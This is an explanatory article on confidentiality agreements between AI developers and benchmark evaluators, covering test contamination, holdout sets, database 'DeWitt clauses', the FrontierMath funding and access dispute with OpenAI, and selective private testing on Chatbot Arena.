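# Disclosure by AI evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements before a benchmark is published

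## What evaluators agree to keep secret, and why

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Companies quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, and customers, investors and governments rely on those scores to judge how capable it is. Many benchmarks come from outside organisations that sign confidentiality agreements with the companies whose models they test, and some of these organisations also take money from those companies. The agreement is usually a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the signatories promise to keep certain information secret, often until a set date.

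Such an agreement affects four parties. The developer is the company that builds the model. The evaluator is an outside organisation that builds a benchmark, runs it, or assesses the developer's claims. Contributors write and check the tasks for the evaluator; on a specialist benchmark they may be mathematicians, doctors or programmers. The public is everyone who reads the score without seeing the contract. Usually only the developer and the evaluator negotiate the terms. Contributors tend to sign a separate agreement with the evaluator, so they may know no more about the developer's involvement than the public does.

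### The life of a benchmark

A benchmark begins when a developer, a government, a charity or the evaluator itself decides what to measure and funds the work. If a developer is involved, it and the evaluator usually sign their confidentiality terms at this stage, before anyone knows how any model will score. Contributors then write tasks with solutions, and other contributors check them for errors. Next, the evaluator privately tests models on the finished tasks, sometimes including models that the developer has not yet released.

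The public first hears of the benchmark when the evaluator announces it and publishes a description and the first scores. What readers can learn then depends on terms that other people agreed on months earlier. Other developers may go on testing new models on the same tasks and citing the results for years, until most models score near the top or the answers leak. The evaluator then replaces the tasks or retires the benchmark.

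### Contamination and holdout sets

Large language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Tasks and answers that are publicly available online are likely to end up in that text, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls this nearly inevitable. A model can then score well by recalling answers. Contamination means that a score is inflated because the model, or the people tuning it, had access to the test material. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key beforehand. An examiner who sees only the marks cannot tell them apart. Outsiders also usually cannot inspect an AI model's training material.

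In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a widely used set of competition mathematics. Up to ten copies made little difference to the models' scores, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to near zero, the level of models that had never seen the test, because the contaminated models had not learned mathematics.

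Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that the gain from leaked information can survive rewording. Singh wrote 2,048 new multiple-choice database and programming tasks, each with four options, and made the right answer depend on a private fact that no one could work out from the task. Singh then compared a version of a model that had learned the fact with one that had not. Learning the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and part of the gain remained even when Singh changed the structure of the task. The tasks are artificial, because a model without the fact can only guess, so the figures do not show how much a leak would raise scores on a real benchmark. They do suggest that an evaluator cannot count on rewording to repair a leak.

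The usual defence is a holdout set, meaning tasks or solutions that the evaluator keeps from the developer to check the developer's scores independently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement of a public set for quick experiments and a private set to which developers have restricted access. The private set also serves as a control for scores on the public set. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 known tasks and 55 of 100 held-out tasks of the same difficulty. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 12.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the 25-point gap. With only ten held-out tasks, the margin would be above 30 points, and a gap of that size could be luck.

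How many tasks to withhold is still debated. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends withholding a large proportion because developers can use published tasks to generate similar training material. The developer also has to accept limits. When an evaluator tests a model that the developer hosts, the tasks pass through the developer's computers, and only a contract or a technical safeguard stops the developer from keeping them.

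Angulo and colleagues, who use the word contamination more broadly, divide it into five types and argue that withholding the tasks prevents only one, the direct leak of a task into training data. If contributors build a private medical benchmark from published case reports, for example, a model may already have learned from those reports. A model may also have learned from text written after the event it has to predict, or have seen so many puzzles of one pattern that a new one doesn't really test it. A model with web access may look up the answer during the test. In an audit of 41 documents that report or describe evaluations, Angulo and colleagues found none that addressed all five types.

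### Secrecy of the test items

Contamination is the reason for the first kind of confidentiality term, which covers the tasks and their solutions. An invented example:

> Neither party shall publish the Tasks or Solutions, or use them to train or tune any model, while the Benchmark remains in use.

Keeping the test questions secret protects everyone who relies on the score, including rival developers, whose models would look worse beside one trained on the questions. The need for secrecy ends when the evaluator retires the benchmark. Questions about topics like making weapons or attacking computer networks are an exception because they can stay dangerous long after that.

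When a test set is secret, outsiders cannot check it for wrong answers, ambiguous questions and tasks that have little to do with the skill the benchmark is named for. Bansal and Maini (2024) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that open test sets let other researchers reproduce the results and improve the test. An evaluator can partly make up for the loss of outside scrutiny by describing the data. For datasets too sensitive to release, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests explaining how the evaluator created and validated the data, possibly with synthetic examples.

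### Secrecy about an unreleased model

Evaluators who test a model before its launch learn things that the developer's competitors would like to know. A developer might therefore ask for this:

> Evaluator shall not reveal the existence, abilities or planned release date of the Preview Model before Developer announces it.

Here the secrecy protects the developer, and most of the reason for it disappears once the announcement is made, though technical details of how the model works may stay valuable for longer. Outsiders lose advance notice, which matters little for an ordinary product but more if the evaluator has found a dangerous ability that people would want to prepare for.

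Business contracts offer models for limiting this kind of secrecy. Dicken explains in *Transparency in benchmarking* that the database company PlanetScale lets customers publish benchmark results except for features still in beta, meaning on trial before general release. Where no event is suitable for ending secrecy, a contract can set a time limit. A July 2024 version of Oracle's *General Terms* requires the software company and its customers to keep each other's confidential information from third parties for three years after receiving it.

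### Secrecy of results, and the DeWitt clause

A term on results gives the developer power over what the evaluator has found:

> Evaluator shall not disclose any score, ranking or finding about the Model unless Developer has first approved the disclosure in writing.

Confidentiality protects the developer from bad news and sometimes from bad testing. Dicken concedes that people often run database benchmarks poorly, out of ignorance or malice. That risk justifies giving the developer time to check the set-up and reply, perhaps a few weeks, but not an indefinite veto. A right to remove particular non-public facts from a report is narrower than a veto, though it also raises questions.

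A developer's veto over publication hides some scores from outsiders and makes the published ones unrepresentative. Suppose five evaluators test a model and get 42, 47, 50, 53 and 58, an average of 50. If the developer approves only the two highest, the published average is 55.5, even though both scores are reported accurately.

Database companies have used terms like this for decades. *Benchmarking Database Systems* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill, 1983) presented a method for comparing relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Oracle did badly in the group's tests. According to figures reproduced in Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, one operation that combines two tables took 1.8 units of time on the commercial version of INGRES and more than 300 on both Oracle and another product, the IDM 500. David DeWitt recalled in an interview for Dyck's *DB Test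 Pioneer Makes History* (2002) that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had phoned the head of his department and demanded that DeWitt be fired. The university refused. Vendors then began to forbid customers to publish benchmark results, and the term became known as the "DeWitt clause".

It is less certain who wrote the first DeWitt clause than the popular story suggests. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) credits Oracle, but Databricks is a competitor. DeWitt told Dyck only that "Everybody soon inserted this clause" and that IBM had not. *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt's history of the test, mentions complaints from a company's chief executive but names neither the executive nor the company.

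That history is also the best evidence of what customers stood to lose. By DeWitt's account, the benchmark became popular because it named real products. With each release, vendors published new figures in response to one another, and they had to fix the weaknesses the tests had exposed. The large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. Two later benchmarks from the same circle each covered a single system, partly to avoid another fight, and vendors ignored them. DeWitt is not a neutral witness to the value of the work, but the contrast between the named and the single-system tests supports his account.

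The DeWitt clause is still in use. Licence terms from Oracle (2026), which a reseller posted in March 2026, forbid customers to publish benchmark results without Oracle's written consent, and Microsoft sets a similar condition for SQL Server 2022. Oracle's cloud customers may not even run benchmarks unless the service specifications allow it. IBM's licence, as Luu quotes it, instead lets customers publish if they reveal their complete method and follow IBM's tuning guidance. Databricks dropped its clause in 2021. PlanetScale has too, and asks testers for everything needed to repeat the test.

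Courts have not settled whether such clauses are enforceable. In 2003 a New York court ruled against the software company Network Associates, which had told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its permission. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* reports that the court found the restriction unenforceable and its wording deceptive. The restriction was in a notice separate from the licence agreement, and Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003) gives this as the reason for the ruling. A court might therefore be more willing to enforce a clause inside the licence.

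AI companies have adopted the same term. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* forbid customers of its AI products to publish benchmarks or performance information, and Luma AI's *Terms of Service* contain a similar ban. These are standard terms for customers. An evaluator who negotiates an NDA for early access to a model can object more easily than a customer, but also has more to lose if the developer withdraws access.

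### Secrecy of the relationship

The last kind of term hides the arrangement itself:

> Evaluator shall not disclose to any person, Contributors included, that Developer has funded the Benchmark, that Developer has access to it, or that this Agreement exists.

The best-known dispute over keeping a developer's funding secret concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from 2024. Secrecy benefits the developer because its score looks like an outside assessment, and it benefits the evaluator because readers have no reason to doubt its independence. There can be a legitimate reason for temporary secrecy. For example, news that a developer is paying for a test of some skill may reveal a coming product, but that reason no longer applies once the product is released.

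When evaluators keep a company's funding secret, outsiders cannot judge a conflict of interest, which is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Contributors also cannot decide for themselves whether to work on a project that the company pays for.

Such a tie can bias a ranking even when everyone behaves well. Bansal and Maini simulated two companies that sell training data and also rank models, using GPT-4o as one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a third model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies on 805 new questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that copy 49% of the time, although neither had leaked a test question. AI judges may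 not behave like human ones, so the size of the bias at real companies is uncertain. But a reader who knows about the commercial tie can at least allow for it, and Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators disclose such ties in a "Financial Incentive Statement".

A contract can keep the relationship secret without a clause as blunt as the invented one. Under Oracle's terms, prices, contract terms and customers' orders are confidential, which is normal in a software sale. Similar wording in an evaluator's contract could cover how much the developer paid and what it received, even if the wording never mentioned funding.

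Evaluators can keep every test question secret and still tell the public who paid for the benchmark. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises them to withhold test sets that are at risk of contamination and also to disclose their relationship with the developer. Contamination happens when test material reaches a model or the people tuning it, and naming a funder does not reveal any test material.

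## The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies progress in AI, built it with professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Models submit answers as short pieces of code, which a computer can grade. The answer is often a single whole number, so a model that had learned the answers could score highly without doing any mathematics.

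### The commission

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch described the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025). OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the statements and solutions of all but a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. OpenAI therefore could not veto results, as a company can under a DeWitt clause, but it had a copy of the test that its competitors could not get.

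More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Their NDAs with Epoch covered only the problems. To prevent leaks, Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. Most of the mathematicians reportedly believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it.

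Epoch announced the benchmark on 7 November 2024. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch's paper went through four versions without mentioning OpenAI.

### The o3 announcement and the apology

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. About seven hours earlier, Epoch had posted the fifth version of its paper with a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." "Support" could mean money, advice or free use of a model. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

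In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, that Epoch had withheld information from the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them. By 24 January Epoch had published a longer clarification, disclosing for the first time that OpenAI owned the problems.

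Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and said that OpenAI should explain its business arrangements with Epoch. Marcus also asked whether OpenAI had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but the company had not replied by the time the article appeared on 21 January.

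A few days later, Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". McAleese said it had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce collected the statements from both sides.

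McAleese's statement covers more than the verbal agreement. A developer can keep a promise not to train on a test and still inflate its score by running the test on many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. McAleese also denied doing this, though only for o1 and o3. Outsiders could not check either assurance. In the comments on the LessWrong post, some readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody outside could verify it and companies often train on data without noticing.

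### What Epoch was free to disclose

Besiroglu's apology and Epoch AI's clarification differ on what the contract allowed. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to much of the data. Someone reading only the apology would conclude that Epoch could have told the mathematicians nothing about either. Epoch wrote in the clarification that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

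The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected OpenAI's name and its access to the data but not the bare fact of corporate sponsorship. Besiroglu had in fact mentioned that Epoch told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab and without doing so systematically. Put together, the statements give this picture:

| Information | What Epoch could say before 20 December 2024 | What Epoch did |
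|---|---|---|
| An AI company is paying for the work | Free to tell contributors | Told some of them |
| The company is OpenAI | Needed OpenAI's permission to say so publicly | Named OpenAI on 20 December |
| OpenAI can see problems and solutions | Barred, according to Besiroglu | Confirmed it in January 2025, after the complaint |
| OpenAI owns the problems | Neither account addresses this | Revealed it in the clarification |

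The first row shows a disclosure that Epoch was allowed to make but mostly didn't. The sentence "An AI company is funding this project" in the contributors' agreements would have been enough. A mathematician who cared could then have asked which company and what it would receive. Epoch might have had to refuse to answer, but the mathematician could have taken that refusal into account.

Epoch probably missed a second opportunity to disclose the arrangement fully after 20 December. Besiroglu said that the restriction had lasted until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI wrote that it "didn't clarify the data access and ownership agreement" when it named OpenAI, and it did not attribute that omission to the contract. According to bruce's summary of the complaint, Epoch still did not contact the contributors about the funding. For about a month, the public knew that OpenAI had supported the test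 on which it had just set a record, but not that OpenAI had most of the answers.

The accounts also differ on timing. Besiroglu describes something like an embargo that ended when o3 launched. The clarification describes a requirement for permission. Before announcing the benchmark in November, Epoch asked to name OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed only shortly before it announced o3. An embargo ends on a known date or event, whereas a permission clause lets the developer choose when to allow disclosure. FrontierMath appeared to be unaffiliated for its first six weeks in public, and readers learned of OpenAI's role on the day the company advertised its score on the benchmark.

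Epoch has not explained why it told only some contributors. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suspected that Epoch stayed quiet because it expected people to object. Another suggested that the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have been in the meetings with OpenAI, or may not have been thinking about the terms of the agreement. Besiroglu's admission that the communication was unsystematic fits the second explanation better but does not rule out the first.

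### Whether the holdout set existed

Besiroglu also wrote in the apology that OpenAI could see much of the data, but not a holdout set "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". The present tense implied that the set was ready, but on about the same day Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was accurate, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

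The clarification changed the description again. Epoch was "finalizing" a holdout set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. So the holdout set did not exist when OpenAI reported o3's score. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in AI, repeats some of the confusion by describing Epoch as having "retained" a 50-problem holdout while OpenAI had nearly everything else.

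In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that such a set would not be a real holdout. If Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can hire others to solve them, or even pay the same people for their solutions. Romer compared OpenAI to a student who gets the exam questions in advance and has plenty of help preparing the answers. Other companies' models would be tested on the same questions without that advance access.

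Romer is right that withholding solutions offers little protection against a developer determined to cheat. A company of OpenAI's size could afford to pay specialists to solve fifty problems, even if each took hours or days. Withholding the solutions does protect against carelessness, such as accidentally including an answer file in the training data. But Epoch had offered the holdout as a way to verify OpenAI's claims without trusting the company, and for that purpose it needed to withhold the problem statements too.

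### What the contributors objected to

The evidence on what contributors would have done had they known is second-hand. AIChief's *AI benchmarking group faces criticism over OpenAI funding transparency* reports that Carina Hong, then a Stanford mathematics PhD student, claimed OpenAI's exclusive access had unsettled several of them. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader guessed that some contributors would have refused to work for any AI company and that many more would have refused to work for OpenAI. Another replied that some would "definitely" have declined, and that nobody knew how many of the roughly 100 mathematicians had been told.

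Participants suggested two possible reasons for refusing. Some contributors probably thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities, and did not want to help a developer reach those abilities sooner. Others may have accepted lower pay because they thought the project was charitable. Job advertisements suggested fees of $300 to $1,000 per problem, and a mathematician might reasonably charge a wealthy company more than a nonprofit funded by donations.

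Several people in the discussion cared more about OpenAI's access to the test than about its funding. One came to see it as "kind of a big deal" that OpenAI could use the test in development while its competitors could not, but still considered the undisclosed funding relatively minor. Access matters, on this view, because a company with its own copy can test hundreds of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. A company that depends on Epoch to run the test gets an occasional score for a finished model, which is much less useful for deciding what to build next.

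Naming OpenAI as the funder would therefore not have been enough. Companies often sponsor research without seeing the raw material, so a contributor who knew only about the funding could still have believed that only Epoch had the problems. Another person in the discussion objected only to Epoch's concealment of the funding and the access.

### The independent test of o3

Epoch published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) reports a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced in December.

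OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, that the released o3 was a different model from the version it had previewed in December. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI also said that the released model could not use as much computing power per question as the preview had.

The test conditions differed too. In its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI says that it had no part in OpenAI's tests and lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). It may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

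The change of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch's 290, a model that solved those 45 and none of the other 110 would still have scored about 16%.

OpenAI had also published a lower figure for o3 in December. Glazer pointed out that the announcements of o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini each contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's test of o3-mini gave 11%. Glazer did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher scores, but suggested it might have used extreme computing power, tools, or the most common of many answers. Epoch's result for o3 agrees with OpenAI's lower figure, while the headlines had used the higher one.

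The retest is mildly reassuring about contamination, because OpenAI had most of the solutions and a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10%. It cannot rule out slight exposure, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that a few copies of a test in the training data barely changed the scores of small models. It also provides little evidence about the December preview, a different model that outsiders could not test on FrontierMath.

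Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch did run its own test of o3 and published an unflattering score, but this was not the assessment Glazer had planned. It used the 290 unpublished problems, and under the contract OpenAI had all of their statements and most of their solutions.

### Disclosure on later tests

In its clarification, Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. By then OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems, which became Tier 4. The original 300 problems are now called Tiers 1–3. Tier 4 began with 50 research-level problems, two of them public.

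Here Epoch fixed the weakness that Romer had identified. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. Because Epoch published the split, readers can make a rough check for contamination. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%) at least once. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern. Eight solved problems are too few to prove much, and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but nobody could have made even this check on o3's score in December 2024.

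Epoch also began to state the terms of individual tests. When it ran xAI's Grok 4 on the benchmark in July 2025, it disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits. It added that it had signed no NDA and would publish the results whatever they were. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch reported that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 problems, which probably lowered the score, and that it had limited the length of the model's output on xAI's advice.

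Epoch AI also discloses corrections. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems and re-graded or re-ran the affected models. Every model that gained a correct answer came from OpenAI, which could look suspicious because OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch published what had been wrong, which models it had checked again and which had answered correctly, but it did not say whether OpenAI could see the two problems.

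Google's models are tested on the benchmark under different terms from OpenAI's. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a test in which Epoch staff typed the Tier 4 problems into Google's research system themselves and collected the answers. The system's developers did not see the problems or watch it work. It solved 23 of 48, a record at the time, with no limit on computing. Epoch took a comparable precaution with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, by running it on another company's computers for data security.

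Epoch AI's *Funders* now publicly lists work for clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, with the year and a short description of each project. Epoch also commits there to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It gives the size of most donations, down to a $70,000 grant for improving FrontierMath, but no amounts for company contracts, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but without the amount they can't tell how much Epoch depended on the money.

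### Ownership and access in 2026

OpenAI still has privileged access to FrontierMath. On the benchmark's current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI says that OpenAI funded the work and "has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", and links to a conflict of interest statement. The project's main page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, has only the vaguer phrase "supported by OpenAI".

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After human checks, it released a second version on 12 June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Together these made up 42% of the original benchmark, and 338 problems remain. Researchers elsewhere had little chance to find the errors in the preceding 19 months because nearly all the problems were secret. The funders' list includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI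 in 2026, so OpenAI appears to have been involved in checking the benchmark as well as creating it.

OpenAI has not always led the rankings, despite its exclusive access. When Epoch released the corrected version, Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked first, according to the 12 June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI had regained the lead by September, when it reported 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had meanwhile changed the figure it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

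The corrected Tier 4 has 41 unpublished problems, so 97.6% is 40 of them, and the fall from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four. If Astra's score covers all 41, the model missed at most one of the problems that Epoch withholds from OpenAI, so access to the other problems cannot explain much of its result. OpenAI's privileged access also matters less now because the test is too easy to separate the best models.

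Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, instead consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch expanded it to 50 problems in July 2026, when AI had solved three (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 31 July 2026). Anyone can read the problems, and there is no list of solutions to leak. Glazer had earlier doubted whether keeping the original benchmark secret was worth the trouble of explaining results on problems that nobody could see.

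Epoch owns Open Problems outright. It withholds the verifiers, which are programs that check whether a proposed answer is correct, and sells access to them to help pay the mathematicians. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that any party may buy access and that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026. A buyer can check its models' attempts as often as it likes, which is the kind of advantage people objected to in 2025. This time, Epoch named the buyer when it launched the expanded benchmark, and OpenAI's competitors can buy the same access.

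## What secrecy protects and what it costs in trust

Epoch's agreement with OpenAI restricted what Epoch could say about the FrontierMath problems and, for a time, about who had paid for them. The usual arguments for confidentiality justify secrecy about the problems much better than secrecy about the payment.

Those arguments rest on four premises: test items lose their value once developers have seen them, some test material could help people do harm, developers give evaluators deeper access when their trade secrets are safe, and deeper access leads to better findings. Each is at least partly true but supports only some kinds of secrecy.

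### The case for confidentiality

The evidence on contamination is a strong reason to keep tasks and solutions from anyone who could train or tune a model on them, including a developer that paid for the benchmark. If an evaluator gives the answers only to that developer, secrecy protects the benchmark from every company except the one with a special stake in it. The risk of contamination is not a reason to hide the funder's name or a model's score.

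The danger of misuse can justify withholding more than a benchmark's questions. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain correct instructions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada adds the case of adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to get around a model's safeguards. A full account of a successful attempt would show readers how to misuse the model. The evaluator can still report that the safeguards failed, so the danger justifies withholding the method but not the finding. The danger of misuse has little bearing on a mathematics benchmark. The UK government's AI Security Institute accepts this in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its summary of talks among ten governments and the AI industry. It expects the tension between openness and preventing misuse to matter less for harmless abilities, such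 as those that public benchmarks measure.

The premise about access is harder to test. A developer risks more by showing an evaluator its training methods and internal records than by letting the evaluator test a product anyone can buy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. They suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as letting only some members of the evaluator's team see certain material, on site and under a strict NDA.

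The comparison makes the premise plausible but doesn't show how much secrecy developers would insist on. A company that threatens to refuse access unless it can veto the results may be bargaining. Brundage and colleagues also report that developers currently grant access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. An evaluator may therefore gain access on terms that stop it from reporting what it finds.

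Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep unreleased models and technical details secret, but it does not require secrecy about the evaluator's relationship with the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have far more access than they have now, and want disclosure of financial ties to be mandatory.

Whether deeper access produces better findings depends on the question. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows exactly how a developer ran a test or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Someone with access to internal records could check. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, from the best of current practice to one at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The argument for them relies on reasoning and comparisons with other industries, because nobody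 has run a trial to see whether evaluators with more access find more. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess AI models.

To produce an ordinary benchmark score, an evaluator only has to send tasks to the model and grade the replies. Access to the training data would help, because the evaluator could search it for the test questions. Early access to an unreleased model lets the evaluator publish sooner but does not make the score more accurate, so it is a weak reason to accept a veto over publication.

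### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Critics of secrecy reply that readers cannot judge a result without knowing who paid for it and who had access to the test. A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows how much this information can matter. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. The method assigns each model a strength, π, and estimates the chance that model A beats model B as π_A/(π_A + π_B). On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

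In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The public records left out private models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate image leaderboard. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories had tested none. The site published a score only for the model that a company chose to release.

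The model Meta chose entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. LMArena, which runs the site, later said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement.

A company that tests many variants may find one that is better, or one that was just lucky with the voters. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect and gave two inconsistent estimates. In their summary, testing ten variants gains about 100 points, but in the detailed account, testing twenty gains about 50. They also ran the test on the real site, where two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

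In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes these figures. It objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose arbitrarily, and it estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note the reply cites, adds that the error shrinks as votes accumulate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* now describes a simulation that uses artificial votes, so the researchers may have revised the simulation. LMArena also says the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores do not really differ.

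LMArena is right about the margins, but a company that publishes only its best score exploits such chance differences. Suppose it submits 27 identical copies of a model, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, as in the researchers' test. The standard error is 21/1.96, or about 11 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value, so the company would gain roughly 21 points without improving the model. The margins narrow with more votes per variant, which probably explains much of the difference between this figure and LMArena's estimate.

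Votes cast after the release also reduce the error. If 3,000 new votes are added to 3,000 old ones, an 11-point error falls to five or six. However, LMArena says it used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of private testing. A score on launch day could therefore be based entirely on the votes that had led the company to pick that variant.

The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that every developer could use it. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear. Readers could not see how many variants a company had tried. Willison argues that letting companies submit dozens of models and publish only the best score rewards them for gaming the site, and that the hidden scores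 would have helped people judge how good those companies are at building models.

Most of the lead researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this in the paper and explain that they began investigating after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than commercial rivals.

LMArena has since tightened its rules. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the score was provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena still allows multiple variants and gives developers the results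 privately, and its policy does not require anyone to disclose how many variants were tested. Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies. LMArena promises in *New Product* that commercial interests will not affect the public ranking, but readers would still benefit from knowing who the customers are.

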